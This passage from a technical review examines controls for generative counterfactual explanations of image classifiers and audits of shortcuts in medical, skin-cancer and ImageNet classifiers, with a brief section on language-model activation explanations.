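| Method | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | Removed the classifier's guidance | 8.6% of decisions still flipped |
| CounterFlow | Trained without the classification loss | 68.9% of images still reached the target class |
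| FeatInv | Gave the generator the class name instead of ResNet-50's features | ResNet-50 chose the requested class for 68% of images |
| RCDM | Trained a new generator on street maps for the same network | The new generator drew details that the first had missed |
| X-ray view edits | Used a classifier trained without the planted correlation | 11% of predictions still changed |

None of these runs randomised the classifier's weights or shuffled its representations between photographs. No such run appears to have been published for the other generative methods discussed so far, although some may be in appendices.

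*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) made randomising the network's weights a well-known control for heatmaps. It also recommends a second version, in which you train the network on shuffled labels and then explain its outputs. For counterfactual edits, either version gives a classifier whose output has no systematic connection with smiling. If edits towards its "smiling" class still regularly produce smiles, the smiles come from the generator.

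The control is harder to interpret for a conditional generator. One has to retrain the generator on the random network's representations, because they are unlike any it has learned to decode. Random layers also preserve much of an image, so the reconstructions may still be good. If so, they could still accurately show what the layer retains, but a good reconstruction would not be evidence that the classifier *learned* to retain anything.

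*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising only the layers nearest the output leaves some statistics of the network's activations almost unchanged. Even an accurate explanation can then stay partly the same, so some similarity after randomisation does not prove that the explanation method has failed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several alternatives to full randomisation, such as reinitialising one block of layers, randomly rotating a representation, or using a partly trained version of the network. These suit different claims. For example, a claim that a particular unit detects fur can be tested with a random rotation, which replaces the unit with an arbitrary direction in the same layer. If visualisations of arbitrary directions look equally meaningful, the unit's visualisation is weak evidence that it has a special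 role.

**Shuffled representations.** One can give a conditional generator the representation of a different photograph and measure how similar the result is to the original. This score is a baseline that a reconstruction from the original's own representation should beat. A stricter version swaps representations only between photographs of the same class. If images generated from a smiling woman's representation match her hair and background no better than images generated from another smiling person's representation, the generator may have used little more than the fact that she is smiling.

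Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose a within-category control of this kind in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity. They want to combine it with other controls in a measure of how much an image depends on the brain signal, but they have not yet validated the measure. They also applied a checklist of ten reporting items to ten studies, and none reported every item in a form that readers could fully check.

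**A second classifier without the shortcut** is usually the most informative control, as the two-attribute case shows. The classifier there uses only the tag, but someone looking at images conditioned on its logit may wrongly conclude that it relies on smiles. A control classifier trained on shuffled labels won't reveal this error if its logit is unrelated to either attribute. Conditioning on that logit changes neither the tag nor the smile, so the method seems reliable even though it will give the same false alarm for every classifier that uses only the tag.

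The control classifier should therefore resemble the real one in everything except the claimed property. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that, in general, a false-alarm rate means little unless researchers say exactly how they made the claim false. If the claim is that a smile classifier relies on the tag, we could train a copy on the same portraits after pasting bold and faint tags on them at random. We would check that changing the tag alone does not affect the copy's output. Then we would run the explanation method on the copy, using a generator trained on the original tagged portraits. If the tag still changes in the resulting images, the generator is responsible. Separately trained classifiers also differ by chance, so it is better to train several copies.

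The X-ray study comes closest to this kind of control, because its classifiers had the same task and differed in the strength of the planted correlation. The 11% in the table is a better baseline than zero for judging the 47% at the strongest correlation.

**A generator trained on other data.** A generator trained on images without the tag is unlikely to draw one unless the classifier steers it to. If a steered edit still puts a pale mark in the corner, this is strong evidence that the mark comes from the classifier. If no mark appears, we learn little, because the generator may be unable to draw it. The control can also fail when the generator's and classifier's training sets contain the same correlation, such as the one between ships and water.

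### Class-changing edits made without a classifier

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, show how convincing an edit can be when the classifier contributes nothing to it. Their method starts from two groups of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder converts each scan into a code w for StyleGAN2, and small networks split this code into a common part c and a part s specific to its group:

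w ≈ c + s.

In the tumour experiment, only scans with tumours have a specific part, s. Adding the s of such a scan to the c of a healthy one adds a tumour, and leaving s out of a tumour scan removes the tumour. To keep the parts separate, training includes a discriminator trained to predict the group from c and a regressor trained to predict s from c. The splitting networks are trained to make both fail. The method uses the labels of the two groups but never the output or gradient of any classifier someone might want to explain.

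He and Gori then tested the edits on a classifier trained separately on real scans. In the table, pixel change is the L1 distance between the original and edited scans.

| Method | Flip rate, adding / removing a tumour | FID, adding / removing | Pixel change, adding / removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 97.7% / 89.5% | 38.6 / 39.4 | 0.003 / 0.005 |
| DiME | 94.7% / 74.1% | 38.4 / 48.8 | 0.026 / 0.025 |
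| FastDiME | 90.5% / 69.6% | 32.4 / 51.4 | 0.017 / 0.016 |
| He and Gori, no classifier | 95.3% / 91.4% | 27.5 / 37.5 | 0.021 / 0.022 |

The edits made without a classifier have the best FID in both directions and the highest flip rate for removing tumours. They take 0.25 seconds per image, compared with 21 for ACE. The classifier's probability also changes smoothly as the edit becomes stronger, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the method had found the classifier's own criteria.

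He and Gori present this as a way to explain classifiers, not as a control. They argue that guidance from a classifier can bring its biases into the edit, such as a reliance on shortcuts. But someone who wants to explain a classifier usually wants to see those biases. Their method would produce the same images for a classifier that relies on the tumour and for one that relies on a scanner artefact that is more common in patients. Because of that difference between the groups, the artefact may appear in the edits even when no classifier uses it.

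The edits in the control run were chosen without information from the classifier, so they show how the two groups differ. The flips show only that the classifier responds to at least part of that difference. Realistic edits and a high flip rate are therefore not enough to show that an explanation method has found a classifier's criteria.

One could use He and Gori's method as a control by comparing edits of the same scan made with and without the classifier's guidance. ACE changed the pixels only about a seventh as much when adding tumours, so it was not drawing the same tumours. It may have found a smaller change that matters to the classifier, or an adversarial pattern. He and Gori also observe that the diffusion methods often added tumours that were small or in the wrong place. They regard this as a defect, but it could help explain the classifier, since it may mean that the classifier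 accepts a small or misplaced tumour.

### The same problem with explanations in words

Some methods use a second language model to describe the internal activations of a first one, and the natural control is a model that sees only the first model's input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this control did as well as or better than two such methods on average. With Llama 3, the control's accuracy was 0.64, and the methods that read activations scored 0.64 and 0.38. With Ministral, the control scored 0.68 and the methods 0.61 and 0.27. When the researchers taught only the first model facts about invented people, neither method recovered any of those facts. Newer evaluations, such as those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), test for information that is missing from the input, and the results are more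 encouraging but mixed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked oracles why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. An oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5 and beat a baseline that could read the full text, but it scored only 1.26 with the final token alone, and even the improved oracles often hallucinate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its descriptions often contain false claims about the input. But the researchers ran something like a control for one use of the descriptions, detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions gave a positive result, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate of positive results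 also tended to move in the expected direction when the researchers made the model more or less likely to suspect a test.

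## Audits of classifiers trained for real use

When researchers audit a classifier trained for practical use, nobody knows in advance which shortcut it takes, if any. Suppose some generated images suggest that a smile classifier relies on the copyright tag. If the decision flips when a generator changes the tag, something in the edit matters. If real photographs give the same result, the generator can't be responsible. And if retraining the classifier to ignore the tag makes it more accurate on portraits where tag and smile disagree, it was probably relying on the tag before. Published audits differ in how many of these checks they include.

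### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues examined classifiers for eight tasks. The classifiers predicted cataracts, low haemoglobin and high long-term blood sugar from photographs of the outside of the eye; sex, smoking and high blood pressure from photographs of the retina; and abnormality and race from chest X-rays. Doctors can see a cataract in a photograph of the outside of the eye, but they aren't trained to read blood sugar from one. The AUC ranged from 0.70 for blood sugar to 0.97 for abnormal X-rays.

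The researchers trained StylEx, the GAN with separately adjustable coordinates, on the same images as the classifiers. They kept the coordinates that most often moved the predicted probability by more than 0.15. They discarded those that moved it in opposite directions, although a classifier could rely on the features those coordinates control. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then looked at the edited images and proposed explanations.

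Doctors use some of the features, such as spoke-shaped opacities for cataracts and an enlarged heart for abnormal X-rays. Others were surprising. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The panel suspected that the classifier had picked up on age and sex, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar, perhaps because a disease of the eyelid glands is more common in people with diabetes.

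An X-ray's exposure also affected the prediction of abnormality, though the paper calls the change overexposure in one place and underexposure in another. The panel's explanation was that portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients, produce more variable exposures. This is plausible because simulations by Xing and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to use the X-ray view as a shortcut.

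The classifiers responded to these edits, but the edit that thickens the eyeliner may also change other features that appeared with eyeliner in the training photographs. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would show whether the classifiers respond to the eyeliner itself. Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to establish causes, and they present the results as hypotheses for later studies.

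One result shows how easy it is to find an explanation afterwards. A higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones look higher in bedside X-rays, and the panel expected these to be more common among Black patients, who are in hospital more often, which would have had the opposite effect. The panel then pointed out that the training data had relatively more White patients among the bedside X-rays. This explanation may be right, but nobody predicted it. The panel could not describe some of the other features.

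### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues went further in checking one of their findings. They audited two smartphone apps, two academic classifiers and a smaller version of a competition winner. Each had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. The audit used 20,260 images from dermatoscopes, which magnify the skin, and 889 ordinary photographs.

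DeGrave and colleagues adapted progressive exaggeration, which trains a GAN to edit images for one classifier. In the original version, the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that the classifier scores similarly. This rewards the generator for adding anything typical of such images, including features that don't affect the classifier's output. The adapted version removes that reward by comparing edited images with real images regardless of their scores. The researchers concluded that any remaining difference between a benign and a malignant edit affects the classifier's output. That seems too strong, because a discriminator can still penalise rare combinations of features.

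They also compared two edits of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. An unwanted change that the generator makes every time appears in both images, so it doesn't mislead the viewer.

The researchers needed ten generators, one for each combination of five classifiers and two kinds of image. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. Two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts, then independently described how the two edits in each pair differed. The dermatologists saw the pairs in random order and did not know which image the classifier had called malignant. They described the first hundred pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned those descriptions into a list of options for the rest.

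The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was an academic classifier tested on dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on. The dermatologists also noted changes in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, texture and a pink tint. Several of these changes raised the predicted chance of malignancy in some classifiers and lowered it in others.

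In the dermatoscope images, hair usually went with benign predictions, but in the ordinary photographs it sometimes went with malignant ones. The cause is uncertain. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggested that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the results for some of the ordinary photographs, but not the usual pattern in the dermatoscope images.

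The researchers tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and running the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, and more malignant predictions from Scanoma, one of the apps, as the researchers had expected from the generated images. This is close to the ideal test of reliance, since it changes one property of a real photograph without using a generator. They did not repeat it for most of the other features because there is no reliable way to, for example, remove an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

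The test also showed that how often a feature changes in the edits is a poor guide to how much it matters. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition classifier, in up to 42% of pairs. But the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by as much as 0.17.

More worryingly, darker background skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions in the ordinary photographs, most often for the competition classifier, which had trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator was changing the skin tone, the lighting or both, and the question is still open. A classifier that relies on either could harm patients with dark skin, but the remedies would differ. Photographs of the same lesion under several kinds of lighting would help to separate the two effects.

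### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, relied much more on real photographs. They searched all thousand ImageNet classes for features that are enough to make a classifier name a class when the object is missing. For example, a classifier that uses bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds may do well on ordinary test photographs, which often show both, but label a feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

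They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Using the training photographs of each class, they took the outputs of the last hidden layer, weighted as in the class's logit, and found the directions in which they vary most. This splits the logit exactly into separate contributions:

f(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant,

where α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l. For hummingbirds, one of the directions corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs.

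For each of the 128 directions with the greatest variance, they started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to increase α_l. The image for the feeder direction showed a feeder and no hummingbird. They used no generative model, so the feeder cannot have come from a generative prior. For each class, they kept the ten images that the classifier gave the highest probability of belonging to that class. A person then compared these with training photographs and heatmaps, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained, including graffiti for freight cars, plants for koalas and water jets for fireboats.

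To confirm some of these features, the researchers sorted nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection by α_l and looked for those that contained the feature but not the object. For each class they illustrate, they found between 77 and 179 photographs that the robust network and three ordinary classifiers all labelled wrongly. Some showed bees on a feeder, which all four labelled "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees. These photographs were unaltered, so a generator's artefacts cannot explain the errors. Since four different networks made the same errors, the cause is probably the ImageNet photographs. However, the pictures contain other things besides the feature. Many of those labelled "hummingbird" showed red flowers, as did the computed image.

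Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Their score is the probability that a real test photograph of a class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A classifier that is never fooled would score 1. They also proposed a repair that needs no retraining, which is to subtract the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the logit:

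f_repaired(x) = f(x) − Σ_spurious max(α_l(x), 0).

For other networks, they looked for the directions that best matched the original ones. The table shows the score and the ordinary ImageNet accuracy before and after the repair.

| Classifier | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
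| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The repair improved every classifier in the table, though most gains were small. The robust ResNet-50 improved most, but the comparison favours it because the researchers used its own α_l to find the photographs. Pretraining on a larger collection helped ConvNeXt-L far more than the repair did. That collection has separate classes for things like bird feeders, so the network is trained to distinguish them from hummingbirds.

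Augustin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested two of the directions with DiG-IN, their method for steering Stable Diffusion. They edited photographs of other objects to increase α_l. Changing the water around an alligator raised the probability of "great white shark" from 0.09 to 0.41, although no part of a shark appeared. Increasing the fireboat direction in a photograph of a grey whale raised the probability of "fireboat" from 0.00 to 0.97. These edits support the claim that the feature is enough without the object.

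Augustin and colleagues also edited photographs to change the activation of single units that an earlier study had marked as spurious. When they removed the sand around a fiddler crab, leaving the crab almost unchanged, the probability of the correct class fell from 0.93 to 0.04 in one photograph and from 0.86 to 0.16 in another. These edits show that the crab without the sand was not enough for the classifier to give the correct class a high probability. Augustin and colleagues also took them as a strong sign that sand would produce the label "fiddler crab" without a crab, but testing that would require pictures of empty beaches.

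### Railway tracks and freight cars

Bender and colleagues looked for shortcuts that no one had planted in a classifier of freight and passenger cars, as part of their 2026 study of DiDAE, which edits one direction of an encoder's representation at a time. The classifier was a linear head on DINOv3, trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs of the two classes. The researchers used an existing sparse autoencoder for CLIP, with 6,144 directions, without fitting it to this classifier.

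Browsing the directions by the photographs that activated them most led first to one named "trains", which dominates the dataset but doesn't help explain how the classifier tells the two kinds of car apart. Ranking the directions by how many verified flips of the real classifier they caused showed that only four caused any. The first, automatically but unhelpfully named "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason to change the label. Railway tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third.

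The researchers also learned from the edited images that the "tracks" direction represented a view down the middle of a track receding into the distance, not rails in general as they had thought. Often no car remained in the edited image, and the classifier labeled the empty track a freight car.

Neuhaus and colleagues had already found the graffiti shortcut for freight cars in another network, using another method, and had confirmed it on real photographs, so this classifier probably relies on graffiti too. The tracks shortcut was new. To test it, Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier on images edited along the tracks direction. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which cut the error by 21.6%.

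This is weak confirmation because it rests on so few photographs. The classifier had made only one error on 28 freight cars with tracks, and one on 17 passenger cars with tracks. If these were the groups in the average, correcting the one freight car error would add about 0.9 percentage points, more than the whole improvement. The edits often rearranged the entire scene, so the retraining may also have taught the classifier to ignore something other than tracks. The study's first author decided which directions were spurious. A simple further test would be to run the classifier on real photographs of empty, receding tracks.

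### Ordering the findings

The table sorts the main findings by the furthest check that the researchers carried out.

| Furthest check | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suggested by an image | Skin tone affects predictions of melanoma; eyelid gland disease helps to predict high blood sugar |
| Output changed on edited images | Eyeliner for low haemoglobin; exposure for abnormal X-rays; hair for skin cancer; sand for fiddler crabs |
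| Effect appeared on real photographs | Pink tint for skin cancer; bees on a feeder labelled "hummingbird" |
| Repair reduced errors on real photographs | The set of 100 spurious ImageNet features; tracks for freight cars |

Editing the eyelids changed the classifier's output, but the evidence connecting those edits with gland disease is weak because it comes only from the panel's reading of the images.

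Later rows usually give better evidence, but the size and design of the test also matter. The evidence for the pink tint is stronger than the evidence for the tracks, because the colour test changed only one property and used more than 20,000 photographs. A repair that adds training images can work for the wrong reason, since almost any sensible extra images may improve a classifier. The repair by Neuhaus and colleagues avoids this problem because it adds no images and removes only specific contributions to the logit. But its score averages over 100 features, so a higher score does not confirm each one.

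### Features that the generator cannot draw

An audit based on generated images cannot find a feature that the generator cannot draw. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint noise pattern and the classifier uses it to recognise the hospital, a diffusion model that removes fine noise will never show it. The edits would show some other feature or fail to change the classifier's decision, and neither outcome would reveal that the classifier relies on the scanner's noise.

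DeGrave and colleagues also warn that their audit reveals little about features that seldom appear in the images, such as patches. Their screening added to this limitation, because they kept a photograph only if the edits for all five classifiers flipped the decision and passed the dermatologists' check for artefacts. This left 92 of the 889 ordinary photographs. If an unusual object made a photograph hard to edit, the screening would have excluded that photograph. StylEx suits a narrower range of images, since Lang and colleagues say that it works well on standardised images such as X-rays but can struggle with photographs that have varied backgrounds, including ordinary skin photographs.

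Tests without a generator can at least show that something is wrong. All five skin-cancer classifiers did poorly on a third collection of 282 photographs, which had more varied skin tones and rarer conditions. None of the classifiers could have trained on this collection. The generated images suggest possible reasons for the poor performance, such as lighting and skin tone, but the researchers did not measure how much of it these reasons explain.

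The choice of examples can also make a shortcut look more common than it is. Bender and colleagues chose the two pairs of images that illustrate each freight-car direction. Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph in their collection only if at least two of four classifiers had mislabelled it. Their scores can therefore be used to compare classifiers, but not to estimate how often a classifier mislabels a photograph of an empty bird feeder. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this problem: they had the dermatologists describe every pair that passed the screening, then counted the answers.

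To find out how common an error is, it is best to measure it on photographs that nobody chose for their effect on the classifier. Augustin and colleagues did this for one error of a CLIP classifier. Their generated images suggested that it mistakes stone arch bridges for steel ones. The classifier labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge".
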